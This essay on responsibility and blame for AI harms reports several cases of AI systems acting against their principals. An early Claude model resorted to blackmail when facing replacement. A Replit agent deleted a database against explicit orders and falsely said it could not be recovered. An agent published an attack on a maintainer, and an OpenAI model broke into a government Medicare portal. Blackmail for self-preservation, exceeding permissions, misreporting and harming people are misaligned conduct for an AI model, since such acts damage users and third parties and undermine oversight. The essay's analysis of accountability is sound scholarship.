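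One reason to hesitate before building the kind of machine Man and Damasio propose is that it might resist being switched off, as might a machine trained to value its permissions. The early version of Claude turned to blackmail when it faced replacement. Another reason is that if they succeeded in giving the machine real feelings, it would be a moral patient, and switching it off might wrong it.

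Man and Damasio answer the first worry by proposing that a machine should feel empathy as well as look after itself. Naoto Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a simple form of this in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They simulated pairs of agents, each of which had to learn by trial and error to keep its own energy at a healthy level. In one simulation, only one of the pair could get food, which it could either eat or pass to its partner.

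Yoshida and Man found that when each agent's well-being depended only on its own energy, the agents did not learn to share, even if they could observe their partner's energy level. They then coupled the agents' internal states, so that one agent's distress lowered the other's well-being. With this coupling, the agents learned to help each other in all three environments tested.

The middle result is the most interesting. Knowing about another's need was not enough to make these agents help, as with the con man who knows exactly what his victims feel. The last result is less surprising, since the researchers had made the partner's hunger bad for the agent as well, and the agent acted to reduce it. Other machines might not need this coupling. An agent rewarded directly for keeping its partner fed might have learned to share without being vulnerable at all.

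The coupling also gives an agent a stake in its partner's welfare, but not in what the partner thinks of it. These agents cannot resent one another, so an agent that let its partner starve would be affected by the shortage but would face no reproach. To test for a stake in others' feelings, researchers would need agents that could object to how they were treated, and would have to show that an objection changed the other agent's behaviour even when it did not affect that agent's energy.

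A further experiment could test whether an agent helps its partner for the partner's sake or to relieve its own distress. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Batson had people watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and gave some of them an easy way to leave. Those who were mainly upset by the sight tended to leave, while those who were concerned for her more often offered to take her place. Yoshida and Man could likewise let an agent break the coupling without penalty. If it did so and kept the food, its earlier help would have been for its own benefit.

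## How people respond when a machine does wrong

People often resent machines. They swear at printers and tell chatbots off. When a machine does serious harm, they may want someone to answer for it, and psychologists have tested whether they blame the machine or the people behind it.

### A pilot called EMEX2

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) presented a version of Sparrow's imaginary war crime to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. The participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that its pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. Some read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. All the participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and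 the general were for the deaths.

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they held Woods more morally responsible than EMEX2. Psychologists often measure such a difference with *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Here it was 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The German figure means, roughly, that the average rating for Woods was higher than almost nine in ten of the ratings for EMEX2.

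But participants still held the machine partly responsible. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. These ratings conflict with Sparrow's claim that people typically baulk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death.

They also held the general more responsible when he had sent a machine (*d* was between 0.58 and 0.73), though still less responsible than Woods when Woods dropped the bomb. Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, and this average hardly differed between the two versions. It is as if some of the blame Woods would have received had passed to the general and the rest stayed with EMEX2.

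Kneer and Christen see this as support for the philosopher John Danaher, who argued in 2016 that machines would create a "retribution gap". Danaher thinks people want to punish someone when they are harmed. If nobody deserves punishment, they may blame the wrong person or lose faith in the courts. But Kneer and Christen asked participants only about responsibility. Someone can hold EMEX2 responsible without wanting it to suffer, and it is hard to see what punishment the participants could have had in mind.

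Asking people how responsible a machine is may also suggest to them that it could be responsible. Kneer and Christen reply that earlier studies had similar results when participants answered in their own words. But results vary with the story. In a philosophical paper on robots and blame, Stedtler and Leventi describe one study in which people blamed a robot almost as much as a human if they thought it was autonomous, and about as much as the surroundings if they thought it wasn't. In another study they cite, people instead assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

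### Being blamed and being blameworthy

In 1386 the authorities in the Norman town of Falaise hanged a pig for killing a child. Perhaps everyone in the crowd blamed the pig, and if a psychologist had asked them to rate its moral responsibility from 1 to 7, they might have rated it well above the middle of the scale. The pig still wouldn't have done anything wrong. A questionnaire can measure whether people respond to someone with blame, but not whether that person is blameworthy, meaning that they deserve that response.

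Even someone who thinks responsibility gets its meaning from the practice of blame can accept that blame is sometimes mistaken, because it usually rests on beliefs, which can be false. Kneer and Christen suggest their participants may have believed EMEX2 was malicious or reckless. If they did, and it was neither, their blame was mistaken by their own standards.

They also suggest that people may talk about machines as if they had intentions without really believing it, because this is an easy way to make sense of them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by telling half the participants that EMEX2 has no intentions or feelings, and seeing whether their ratings fall. Even if the ratings stayed high, we would need an argument that EMEX2 could do wrong, such as Semler's argument that a robot could respond to moral reasons.

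The ratings don't settle whether the general deserved more blame either, and the story leaves out what he knew about EMEX2. If he had good evidence that it would respect a surrender, he may have done nothing wrong. If its makers had warned him that it might not, he may deserve more blame than a man who loses self-control in battle.

Danaher worried that manufacturers and users might try to escape blame by encouraging the public to wrongly blame a machine. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment suggesting that this could work. In it, people in charge avoided more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person.

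There is less to stop us from unfairly blaming a machine than a person. Stedtler and Leventi note that wrongly blaming someone normally has social consequences for the accuser, so people need evidence before they blame. They report that people revise their blame when new evidence comes in, but can be biased when they are under less pressure to justify it, for example when judging outsiders. If Ruth wrongly accuses Daniel, he will protest and the neighbours may take his side, whereas nobody is likely to defend the cat feeder.

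### Apologies in the laboratory

Companies want customers to forgive machines for mistakes, so researchers have tested what a machine should say after making one. Stedtler and Leventi report that people preferred robots that took the blame for a mistake to those that blamed the user or the whole team. In another experiment they cite, by Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did.

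Stedtler and Leventi worry about what men learn from a female voice that apologises whenever something goes wrong, since there is some evidence that people carry habits over from robots to other people. They suggest that designers might sometimes let an awkward error disrupt people's expectations rather than smoothing it over.

Liking a machine is different from trusting it. Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023) had 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory imagine driving a friend to hospital in an emergency. A robotic assistant in the car warned them of police ahead and told them to keep their speed down. On arrival, they learned there had been no police. The assistant then gave one of several responses, including a plain "I am sorry", an emotional apology for deceiving them, and an explanation that it had expected them to drive recklessly because they were upset.

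None of the assistant's responses fully restored people's trust. The plain apology, which didn't admit to deception, worked best overall. But among people who had been told that the assistant had deceived them, the explanation worked best. The researchers thought that people who heard only "I am sorry" had assumed the false warning was a malfunction.

The message that disclosed less restored more trust, so the trust an apology restores is a poor measure of how good the apology is. If Ruth's machine apologises so nicely that she relies on it again, but its camera still mistakes shadows for food, the cat is worse off than if the apology had not convinced her.

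Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had participants work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes, then apologised, explained itself, made a promise or denied fault. After several mistakes, nothing it said fully restored its reputation. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a machine that keeps making mistakes can't preserve its reputation indefinitely through what it says.

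Neither experiment shows whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one. To test that, researchers could vary whether the machine's explanation was true and whether anyone had fixed the fault, then see whether people's trust depended on those facts or on the wording. Participants also had nothing at stake after filling in the questionnaire. People who have lost money or whose reputations have been damaged may want more than an apology, and may have to get it from someone other than the machine.

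### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, flew to Toronto and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

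He sent Air Canada a screenshot of the conversation and kept asking. Eventually a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would correct it. This was a reasonably honest explanation, and it may have helped later customers, but Moffatt still didn't get his money. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

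In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one page was more reliable than another. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

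Rivers could hold Air Canada responsible without deciding whether a chatbot could be a moral agent or knowing how this one worked, which the airline hadn't explained. In Butlin and Viebahn's terms, the airline had used a machine to make an assertion to a customer. It had to answer for the chatbot's statements just as it would for a misprinted timetable.

The case was easy in some respects because Moffatt had a screenshot, the chatbot's statement was plainly false, and he had dealt only with the airline. It would have been much harder if, like Vallor and Vierkant's patient, he had been harmed by a system that several organisations ran together. Even so, he had to pursue a large company for more than a year over a few hundred dollars, and most people would probably have given up.

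### Confessions from Replit and Grok

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. When he asked it what had happened, it wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to recover it.

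Many news reports quoted the agent's confession as if they had found the culprit. If Daniel said that he had panicked, he would be offering an excuse, and we would have some reason to believe him. The agent's statement is much weaker evidence, because models often leave out or invent the causes of what they do. Anthropic's research on emotion concepts makes it conceivable that some state like panic contributed to the deletion, but nobody had examined the agent's internals to check. The false statement about recovery mattered more than the confession, since Lemkin could have permanently lost his data if he had believed it.

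Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded differently. He apologised, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund, and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. He could not have said what went on inside the agent either, but he could make the same accident less likely, and customers could check whether he had done so.

A few months later, around the end of 2025, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women and children to show them in revealing clothes. One image showed two young girls. A user then asked Grok to write a heartfelt apology, and it posted one full of regret. Journalists quoted it, and several news organisations reported that Grok had apologised.

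Kyle Orland pointed out in Ars Technica in January 2026 that Grok had also posted a defiant message telling people to get over it, because another user had asked for one. Grok's apology was therefore no more real than its refusal to apologise. Reporters who quoted only the apology made it look as though someone had accepted responsibility, but xAI, the company that made Grok, was answering journalists' questions with an automatic message accusing the press of lying.

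This is close to what Danaher feared, except that journalists did the scapegoating, so the company hardly had to do anything. Even a sincere apology from Grok would have left out the people who had asked for the pictures and those who had let Grok make them. The British regulator Ofcom directed its demands to X and opened a formal investigation in January, while Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X limited the image tool to paying customers and later said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people in this way. X made both changes under government pressure, and Grok's apology probably had very little to do with them.

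### An operator without a name

The victims in these cases at least knew which company to complain to, but Scott Shambaugh did not. He is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026, he turned down a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published an article attacking him by name and later posted an apology.

The agent's operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. According to *The Accountability Gap* (Jonas, 2026), the operator described the agent as a social experiment and claimed to have neither told it to attack anyone nor read the article before it appeared.

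If this is true, it is a fairly weak excuse. Someone who lets an agent publish anything and reads none of it should expect that some of it may be about real people.

Jonas is too pessimistic in describing such a defence as opening a legal and ethical void, because somebody set the agent up and left it running, and that person bears some responsibility. Shambaugh can't find out who it is. This makes the operator's explanation almost worthless to him, because he can't check it, ask a further question or hold the operator to any promise. He was attacked under his own name by someone who risks nothing by staying anonymous. This vulnerability gap comes from the operator's anonymity rather than from anything peculiar to AI, and a rule that every such agent must have a traceable owner would narrow it considerably.

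### The Medicare portal

OpenAI has given the most thorough public answer so far for something a machine did, in a case in Australia. In June 2026, one of its models was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation when it broke into a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

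The Australian government didn't find out for nearly three months. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, keeps for tip-offs from the public. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received this notice.

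The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later in September. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September. A parliamentary committee on AI also wanted to question someone from the company. Altman declined to appear, and on 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in to answer for it.

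Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Kwon's opening statement, in which he apologised because "our models" had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". His excuse was that nobody at OpenAI had intended the breach, but he still treated it as something for OpenAI to apologise for. People had spoken differently about the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The headline of WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* attributes it to the models, and a speaker in the story compares the agent to a pupil who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. This comparison invites us to blame the pupil and forget the people running the exam.

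The committee was at least as interested in the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He then largely gave up this excuse, saying the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

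Philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps concentrate on what the machine did. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen that this model would break into this portal, but people there knew about it by 12 August and took another four weeks to tell the Australians. People made that decision, so there is no gap in responsibility for it. The same is true of Air Canada's continued refusal to pay Moffatt after it admitted that its chatbot had misled him.

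The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* suggests that the hearing drew less publicity because Kwon came instead of Altman. But Kwon was in a much better position than Vallor and Vierkant's airline agent because, although he had not broken into anything himself, he could speak for the company that had to change. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, monitor new models more closely during training, and review its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

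The committee could not easily check what he said, since much of it rested on OpenAI's review of its own records. Some independent evidence emerged on 23 November, when the government released almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. These confirmed how late OpenAI's email was, but they also embarrassed the government. Information Age reports that nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for a day and a half, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Like OpenAI, Australian officials ended up having to explain themselves.

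On 10 November the government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans to set up a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review also suggested a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

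Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would have to show what the company had failed to do, but not that the model was guilty of anything. Rivers similarly asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. The offence is narrower than Kiener's strict answerability, under which even a careful company would owe its victims an explanation, though a duty to report incidents would partly meet that obligation. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, as pilots already can. That seems sensible, because OpenAI might have taken even longer to send its email if it had expected a prosecution.

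None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but doesn't create any, and the government doesn't expect to introduce its bill until 2027. OpenAI seems unlikely to face any penalty for the breach. The federal police told the inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor and avoided saying whether OpenAI had broken the law.

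OpenAI has apologised, explained itself and promised to do better, but Australians have little power to make it keep the promise. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Both acknowledged that they currently decide whether to tell anyone.
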